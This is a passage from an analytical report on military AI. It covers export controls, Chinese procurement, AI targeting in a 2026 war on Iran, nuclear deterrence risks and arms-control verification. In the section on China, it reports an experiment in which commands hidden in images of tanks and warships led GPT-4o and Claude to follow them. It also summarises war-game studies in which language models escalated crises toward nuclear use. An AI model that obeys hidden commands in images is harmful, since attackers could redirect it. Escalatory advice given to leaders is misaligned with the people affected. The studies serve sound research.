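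Washington could give up some of this advantage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Smugglers also weaken export controls. Trade data suggest they moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

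Elbaum argues that distillation makes export controls insufficient because it lets a Chinese company train a good model with less computing power. That is true for matching a single model, but the controls have more effect on how many copies China can run at once, which matters for large cyber campaigns or for planning thousands of missions. They do little to stop a drone from recognizing a tank, since that takes only a small processor.

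Elbaum also proposes giving the Pentagon exclusive access to breakthrough models for a period before their public release. This would delay distillation, because rivals could not query the models until then. But the companies would lose sales during that period, and the military would gain only if it could use the models before the period ended.

Military data are harder for a rival to obtain than chips. By the end of 2024 a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of frontline drone video, which developers can use to train software to recognize targets. China has not fought a war since 1979. It can simulate battles and photograph American ships in peacetime, but it cannot be sure that an enemy will look or behave the same way in combat.

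Skilled organizations may provide the longest lead. Engineers, pilots and commanders who have worked together for years know many things nobody has written down, so a rival cannot download or buy that knowledge.

### Which militaries can use a new technology?

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that adoption of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization must change to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require extensive organizational change, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change how it recruits and fights. Newer groups adopted it more readily than long-established ones such as the Basque separatist group ETA.

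Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. He expected technology that companies develop for civilian customers to spread quickly, so the first military to adopt it would have only a brief advantage. He expected applications that only a military would develop to spread more slowly.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli are more confident that leaders can stay ahead. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. Before the First World War, Germany needed about three years to build a battleship similar to HMS Dreadnought, because its shipyards and steelmakers already had most of the necessary skills. A stealth fighter contains many advanced parts that affect one another, and stolen plans leave out much of what its designers learned by experience. China obtained a lot of information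 about American stealth aircraft, but its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and early J-20s used Russian engines.

China has since built an estimated 300 or more J-20s, while the United States stopped at fewer than 200 F-22s. Gilli and Gilli were right that copying such an aircraft would be slow, but a country that catches up slowly can still eventually produce more than the leader.

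An open-weight model avoids much of the difficulty they describe, because anyone who downloads it gets the result of the developer's experience, though not the military network around it. Their theory therefore fits AI that links satellites, aircraft and missiles, where American forces have decades of practice. Horowitz's theory is a better fit for cheap drones with commercial software. Ukraine quickly built new units and tactics around these drones with far less money than the United States, while the Pentagon was struggling to buy thousands through Replicator.

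By Horowitz's standard, China has money and a strong commercial AI industry, but its military may struggle to make the necessary changes. Xi Jinping has repeatedly purged the military's leaders. By the end of January 2026, five of the six officers appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 had been dismissed or were under investigation. Officers who fear for their careers are less likely to report that an expensive new system has failed a test.

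### What Chinese officers expect from AI

China's military uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for warfare in which AI is built into sensing, command and weapons. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It also warned of a "growing technological generation gap" and admitted that its forces were still far behind the world's leading militaries.

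The American third offset contributed to this worry. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) describes how Chinese officers closely studied the initiative and American research programmes. They feared that AI would open a new gap just as China was closing the one in precision weapons. They also saw an opportunity, since every military would start with fairly little experience. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people could no longer keep up with the speed of machine decisions.

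Xi called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces at the Communist Party congress in October 2017, about three years after the United States launched the third offset. The Soviet Union and Russia had taken about as long to revise their plans in response to precision strike. American policy was probably not the only cause, because Chinese strategists were also impressed when Google's AlphaGo program defeated one of the world's best players of the board game Go in March 2016.

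Chinese officers write about obstacles as well. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Many writers thought China was behind the United States in developing and fielding military AI. They worried about protecting networks, keeping communications working in a major war and building AI that soldiers could trust. CSET notes that American officers share some of these concerns. Military writers in both countries can make a stronger case for funding by stressing how far behind they are, but the problems the Chinese writers describe are specific enough to take seriously.

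In the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) also stress integration as the key to China's plans. They describe the most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding the American military by mid-century. Leaders who plan that far ahead do not need to close every gap between AI models within months.

### What China is buying and showing

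Procurement records are better evidence than speeches because they show what particular units want. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The number rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

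Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 with a stated value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The researchers saw only public notices, so secret programmes could be much larger. Their figures suggest many experiments and minor purchases but cannot show how much China spends on AI weapons.

In the same records, state-owned companies and research institutions with old defence ties made up 11 of the 15 largest winners of military contracts. Yet of the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those had been founded since 2010. Few of them are under American sanctions. Some may have hidden ties to the state, but McFaul and colleagues have good evidence that the Chinese military can draw on a wide civilian industry, which Soviet planners could not do for computers.

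*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. China's military wanted AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking, and finding targets on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Some units also sought advanced American-designed chips. CSET, which published the study, takes this as evidence that looser export controls would help China's military. The requests show what the military wants, but many of the systems may never work or reach a combat unit.

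At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside crewed fighters. Work had much the same kinds of machine in mind when he talked about human-machine teaming. Earlier that year, the state arms company Norinco had shown an autonomous military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model. Parades and exhibitions do not show how well such machines handle jamming, bad weather or enemy deception.

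Chinese experts regard the war in Ukraine as a new stage in the use of drones and autonomous systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation's (2025) review of writing by military units, defence academics and well-known commentators. China's problem differs from Russia's and Ukraine's because most small drones cannot fly across the roughly 130 kilometres of sea between China and Taiwan. Chinese forces would need larger drones, or ships and aircraft to carry the small ones.

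### Copying, countering or shifting the contest?

China is mainly copying the American idea of building AI into a network of sensors, crewed vehicles and autonomous machines. Its companies also copy American AI models, at least in part. China could not match American precision strike in the 1990s, but it now has a large industry to draw on and can compete with the United States more directly.

China is also looking for ways to counter American AI. Cheung describes an experiment at a Chinese university with close military links, in which researchers hid written commands inside pictures of tanks and warships. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly followed the commands. An army could similarly try to protect its vehicles by painting them with patterns that mislead an enemy's software. Newer models and specialized military systems may be harder to fool, and the experiment does not show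 that the technique would work on a battlefield.

China's factories are the strongest evidence that it can shift the contest. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the motors, batteries and cameras in other countries' drones. Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, had to ration batteries to its customers after China imposed sanctions on it in October 2024. If both sides have similar software, the country that replaces its losses faster has the advantage. The shift may owe more to commercial success than to a military plan, but it works against an American strategy meant to offset China's greater numbers.

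### Russia's use of AI and drones in Ukraine

Russia has no AI laboratory close to the leading ones. In Ukraine it has instead combined large numbers of drones with often fairly simple software. It now builds its own version of Iran's Shahed attack drone and sometimes launches hundreds in a night. In 2024 it set up Rubikon, a unit that develops drone tactics and trains other forces, and in 2025 it made uncrewed systems a separate branch of its military.

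Jamming has been one of the main reasons to add AI to drones. If an operator loses the signal, the software can keep following a target the operator has already chosen. Russia also countered jamming without AI by controlling drones through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. It used these drones effectively against Ukrainian supply roads during the fighting in Kursk in 2024 and 2025.

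Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that Russia was using the V2U, a drone that could search for and select targets by itself. It carried a Chinese-made computer with a small Nvidia processor. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing foreign parts in Russian weapons, but its investigators had recovered examples of the drone. Russia had obtained a processor of this size despite Western sanctions, and it did not need a leading AI model to use it.

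## How military AI could change the risk of war in a crisis

AI could make a crisis between nuclear powers more dangerous in four ways. It could find hidden missiles and submarines, speed up attacks until people no longer check them properly, help hackers disable command systems, or make one government believe that its rival will soon have an unbeatable lead. Drones that choose their own targets have made the war in Ukraine deadlier, but they do not threaten any country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

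### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

AI could search data from satellites, drones and radio receivers for mobile missile launchers and follow each one from sensor to sensor. A government that thinks an enemy is tracking its missiles may scatter them or get ready to fire them early, and the enemy could mistake either step for preparations to attack.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes how the United States, China and Russia have used the search for these missiles as a model project for bringing AI into their forces. All three want to be able to destroy the missiles and fear falling behind in digital technology. An older press report, reposted by DSIAC as *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, describes secret American research on tracking mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

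*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses a claim that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with drones, could track truck-mounted launchers in real time. Adding the drones would greatly reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs. With the satellites alone, a truck could have been out of sight for 24 minutes when the attacker fires. If the warheads take ten minutes to arrive, a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 17 kilometres from where it was last seen. If each warhead destroys trucks within three kilometres, the attacker would need at least 33 to cover that area. With continuous tracking up to the moment of launch, the attacker would need at least three. For 100 trucks, the total falls from 3,300 warheads, nearly the whole American stockpile, to 300.

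China has more reason to worry about this than Russia. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol, but its submarines are much noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, out of range of most of the United States. China's silos are easy to find, so it relies heavily on truck-mounted missiles to retaliate.

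A side that uses software to search for mobile launchers has to cope with mistakes. Suppose 100 launchers are hidden among 99,900 similar trucks, and the software recognizes 95 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the other trucks for launchers. It will report 1,094 launchers, of which only 95 are real, and it will miss five. Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

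AI has improved greatly and can help a country find an enemy's missiles, but the enemy can also use it to hide them, for example by designing decoys, testing camouflage and planning routes that avoid satellites. Edward Geist, a RAND analyst, argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help deception at least as much as detection.

Submarines are even harder to find. In a thought experiment, researchers at OpenAI suppose that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have advanced by a century at the old rate, and the newest American missile submarines would face sensors that their designers had not expected until long after the boats retired. Software can speed up the analysis of sound, but someone still has to put the sensors in the sea. A drone that can detect a submarine within 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres,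 so watching 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 32,000 drones. If quieter submarines halved the detection range, it would take about 127,000.

AI could also improve missile defences by telling warheads from decoys. If the United States has to fire four of its 44 long-range interceptors at each warhead to be confident of a hit, it can engage 11. If perfect software meant it needed only one interceptor for each warhead, it could stop 44. That would hardly matter to Russia, but a country with 30 surviving warheads could have them all intercepted.

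In *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment argue that AI cannot give any country total dominance while its rivals can still retaliate. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident and thinks a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible.

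The obstacles to a disarming attack support Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view for now, at least for the United States and Russia. An attacker would have to find nearly all of its opponent's nuclear forces at once, and it could not rehearse the attack. But a government may put its forces on higher alert without proof that they are vulnerable. Better sensors and guidance for precision strike likewise worried nuclear planners long before anyone could carry out a disarming attack. A country with a few dozen launchers and no quiet submarines faces a danger closer to that of the 1950s, when a surprise attack might have destroyed most of a bomber force.

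### Faster targeting in the Iran war

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best evidence so far of how AI affects the speed of an attack. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how American forces used the Maven Smart System. The system grew out of Robert Work's Project Maven, and the software company Palantir now builds it. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture, then helps officers rank targets, choose a unit and a weapon for each, and review the damage to produce the next list. A Pentagon official said commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

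According to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

One of the first day's missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Earlier reports gave higher figures. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a toll of at least 175 and said a preliminary American finding was that the United States was responsible. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

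The role of AI in the strike is still disputed. In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the compound was probably on a list that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had built over decades. The military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Officials also told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* in the Oman Observer.

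Later reports described a larger role for AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's inquiry, which found outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

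These accounts are compatible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. The original error was therefore human. Maven may then have recommended the target based on that error, and officers approved the recommendation without catching the mistake.

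It is less clear that speed prevented them from catching the error. If a careful check takes one person an hour, 1,000 targets need 1,000 hours of work, or about 42 people working around the clock for a day. The building had been on a list for years, so they could have checked it weeks earlier. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Pentagon had also ended a programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025. A similar error led American bombers to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when no AI was involved.

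More sophisticated software might have prevented the Minab strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. An automatic comparison with public maps could have flagged the school for a person to review. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up existing errors.

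The number of mistaken strikes depends on how many strikes are carried out as well as on the error rate. If 1 per cent of targets are wrong, 100 strikes a day produce one mistake and 1,000 produce ten. If AI halved the error rate, 1,000 strikes a day would still produce five mistakes.

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so a mistaken strike could not set off a nuclear war. In a war with China, the same sequence of an old database entry, a quick recommendation and a hurried approval could end with a missile hitting a nuclear command post. Because of entanglement, Chinese leaders might not be able to tell a mistake from the start of a disarming attack. If both sides were using AI to strike faster, those leaders would also have less time to find out.

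Fast targeting may tempt leaders to start a war they expect to win quickly, but the Iran war should discourage them. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

Faster software can also give people more time to think, especially in early warning. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI could make nuclear warning systems more accurate. If the chance of an attack on a given day of a crisis is one in 100, and a system gives a false alarm on one day in 100, about half of its alarms are real. Cutting false alarms to one day in 10,000 raises that share to about 99 per cent. However, officers would then have good reason to trust the system, so they would be less likely to catch the rare false alarm. Engineers would also have to train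 and test it largely on simulations, since nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack.

On the battlefield, this mechanism works mostly as it did with precision-strike weapons. NATO and the Warsaw Pact each had reason to hit the other's best weapons early, and AI shortens the time in which rivals can do the same. It would resemble the nuclear case only if governments also used AI to speed up decisions about nuclear retaliation.

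### Language models in simulated crises

Maven helps officers choose targets, but officials may also ask a language model whether to attack at all. Researchers began testing the models' judgement in 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear war. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive.

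Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an accident replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

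The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents escalated moves that were already extreme. No model made a concession, although eight of the options allowed one. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

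GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that tested a model only in slow crises could misjudge how it would behave in a fast one. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of playing out whole crises. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team varied the country and some of the wording to make 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to every model five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

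The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect what the models had learned about real policies.

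Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because the two studies count differently. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, still far below the 64 to 86 per cent in the table. The rest of the difference probably comes from his games, in which each side reacted to the other's moves and the models were trying to win a contest with no real lives at stake.

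The models' inconsistency is a more practical worry. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers to the same prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks only once will not see this variation and may assume the model would always give the same answer.

Human advisers are inconsistent too. Many of John F. Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and some changed their minds within days. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with those of the models, so their study cannot show whether the models are more or less dangerous than people. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies with newer ones.

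The two earlier offsets, which relied on nuclear weapons and guided bombs, offer no precedent for AI models that advise leaders on whether to use weapons. The results are a good reason to keep today's models away from nuclear decisions, but they are weak evidence about how a president would act after reading a model's advice.

### Attacks on command systems

A country can have hundreds of missiles safe from attack and still be unable to retaliate if its orders do not reach them. AI can help hackers find flaws in the software that carries warnings and orders, and test ways to exploit those flaws. If a warning screen goes blank in a crisis, the country may suspect that an attack is coming and act before it loses more of its network.

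The United States has shown interest in this kind of attack. The New Republic describes a policy of stopping an enemy's missiles before they take off, called "left of launch". Since 2014 it has come to include cyberattack and sabotage as well as air and missile strikes. The magazine says such methods worked against North Korean missile tests under Barack Obama, although outsiders cannot easily tell a sabotaged missile from a badly built one.

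AI makes such operations cheaper, as with GLM-5.3's attacks on the Firefox browser. It can also find flaws in systems that experts have trusted for years, such as the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026. Nobody has shown that either capability could disable a nuclear command system. These systems are usually much more isolated than an office computer, and several separate links may carry the same order. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of cutting each of five independent links, the chance of cutting all five is 59 per cent. That is far too low for an attacker to rely on in a disarming strike, but high enough to worry the defender.

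The defender also has trouble judging the threat. It can count a rival's silos by satellite, but it cannot see whether the rival has hidden code in a network. If the attacker proved that the code was there, the defender would remove it. Cyber weapons are therefore poor deterrents, and each side may overestimate the other's.

Governments may respond by arranging to retaliate without a working chain of command. *Out of the Loop Again* gives the example of Dead Hand, a Soviet system for retaliating if an attack destroyed the leadership. In 2019 two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible, because it leaves people less chance to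 back down. It would also leave them less chance to stop a mistake.

Countries have safer remedies. They can use AI to find and fix flaws before an enemy uses them, and they can keep separate links that run on different software. Britain's prime ministers write letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, so cutting communications would not reliably prevent retaliation. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that the United States should pay urgent attention to resilience and governance, as well as to new equipment, as it modernizes its command systems.

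The pressure to automate closely resembles the pressure that nuclear weapons created. AI-assisted hacking could lead governments to give commanders advance authority to retaliate, as Dwight Eisenhower did with nuclear weapons. The secrecy of the weapon is new, because Eisenhower knew roughly what a Soviet bomber could do, while a government today may not know whether an enemy is already inside its network.

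### Fear of a decisive lead

The last danger could arise before anyone has built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. If one country is close to building it, a rival may expect that country to gain permanent military dominance or to lose control of the AI. Either prospect gives the rival a reason to attack the project while it still can.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this the basis of a strategy. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, no country would try to build a dominant AI, because it would expect its rivals to stop it, first by covert sabotage, then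 by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing its data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They describe MAIM as "a deterrence dynamic which may soon exist between major powers", and think careful management could keep it from leading to war. Data centres are large, use a lot of power and depend on many suppliers, so there are many ways to disrupt them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM rests on threats of military escalation. If companies protect their projects well against hacking and sabotage, states could enforce MAIM only with missiles, which would be very unstable. A country that invests in cybersecurity for good reasons could therefore make a missile attack more likely.

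Another weakness of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it requires a country to act before the danger is obvious, whereas mutual assured destruction requires it to respond to a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. The country would have to rely on evidence about what a rival's engineers are doing, and the same chips can run a customer service program or train a more powerful model. A threat deters poorly if nobody knows what would trigger it.

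An attack might also achieve little. For example, a government might rate the harm of nuclear war at 100 and the harm of living under a rival's dominance at 50. If it thinks that bombing the rival's data centres carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the expected harm of bombing is 10. If bombing would certainly stop the rival's project, it makes sense once the chance of dominance without an attack exceeds 20 per cent. If the rival has copies of its models and other data centres, so that bombing reduces the chance of dominance by only a quarter, the threshold rises to 80 per cent.

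How desperate the follower feels also depends on how fast AI is improving. If the useful output of AI doubles every year, a country six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's output and a good chance of catching up. If AI starts to improve itself so quickly that output doubles every month, a country six months behind has less than 2 per cent of the leader's output.

Even then, the leader would need time to turn better AI into weapons, and the follower would still have its nuclear forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country far behind in AI only temporarily, because it could not protect its forces fast enough. That is possible, but it assumes that superintelligence could quickly solve the practical problems of finding submarines and tracking trucks.

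The nuclear record gives some grounds for optimism. While only the United States had the atomic bomb, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build one. Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in the mid-1950s. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. However, other nuclear facilities have been attacked in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

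On this record, a nuclear power is much more likely to face sabotage of its AI projects than open bombing. The precision-strike case is also reassuring, because Soviet officers expected to fall behind and did not start a war to prevent it. The fear of a decisive AI lead most resembles the fear of the bomb in the late 1940s. It could be more dangerous, though, because a government today has to guess what its rival's next model will be able to do, whereas the Soviet Union could see roughly what it had to match after Hiroshima.

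## What limits on military AI have been agreed and could be checked

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The general laws of war apply to attacks that use AI, but the promises governments have made about military AI are political and not legally binding.

### Promises between Washington and Beijing

The most specific promise came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had never said this together before. The wording covers only the decision itself, so a president could order a launch because software had reported an incoming attack, ranked the options and recommended one, and still keep the promise. The two leaders did not agree on any way to check compliance.

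When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but China used "AI" in its list of the results (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

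Such a channel could still be useful. If an American drone lost contact with its operator and flew towards a Chinese warship, a quick explanation might keep the crew from treating it as an attack. But the channel would only help if someone answered, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Xinhua also reports that the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum may matter more than the AI channel, since officers would be the first to see a drone go astray.

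The American and Chinese governments describe their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differently. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has also given two versions of what Trump and Xi have already agreed. He first said they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would let a general approve an offensive and leave every target in it to software, whereas the broader one would not let a drone pick its own target. Even the broader version would probably have permitted the strike on the school in Minab, because officers approved that target.

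China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). China has not confirmed the understanding, which so far is known only from one official's description of a conversation.

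### The UN talks and the summits

Many more countries have taken part in talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and some other arms. Its members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, their review conference in Geneva failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty because the United States, Russia and other military powers objected, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

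Government experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the 128 member states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. The new mandate is a small step forward, because the experts' previous one covered only elements of a text. But the countries that blocked a treaty this year can do so again in 2028.

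Supporters of a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots puts their number at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. In the 1990s, governments unhappy with the same convention's rules on landmines negotiated a separate ban, which most of the world joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make them less acceptable, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them in large numbers.

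The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain produce only voluntary principles, and they have lost the support of both the United States and China. Both countries endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China both declined.

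The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, covers AI in general. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed.

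### What an outsider can see

Satellites could count missile silos in 1972, but they cannot count AI models, because a model is a file. A drone also looks the same whether its software waits for an operator or chooses targets by itself.

Large computing sites are much easier to find. A site with 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, so it needs a big building, a substation and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The photographs do not show what the chips are computing, much as pictures of a missile silo did not show how many warheads the missile carried.

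Some tests are visible too. A rival watching a drone swarm over a test range may notice that the drones keep manoeuvring together while jammers cut their radio links, which suggests that software is controlling them. In a war, it can collect wreckage, as Ukraine did with the Russian V2U drone. But software can change quickly, so a drone that needed an operator during the test may not need one a week later.

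Rules of conduct avoid some of this difficulty because they apply to what a machine does rather than what is inside it. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and crews could see whether the other side was obeying. Two navies could agree to keep uncrewed boats a certain distance from crewed warships, and radar would show a violation at once. A rule that only a human operator may open fire would be much harder to check, because a shot looks the same whether a person or a machine ordered it.

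### Monitoring a large training run

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, is one of the most detailed proposals for inspecting AI development. It builds on the fact that training a leading model takes a huge number of specialized chips.

Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations unless inspectors can examine the run. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so a run at the limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 100,000 chips working for 29 days.

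The inspectors first need a register of chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so they could record each chip as it left the factory and track its later owners. Software built into every chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's parameters without revealing them, and a different model would almost certainly give a different code.

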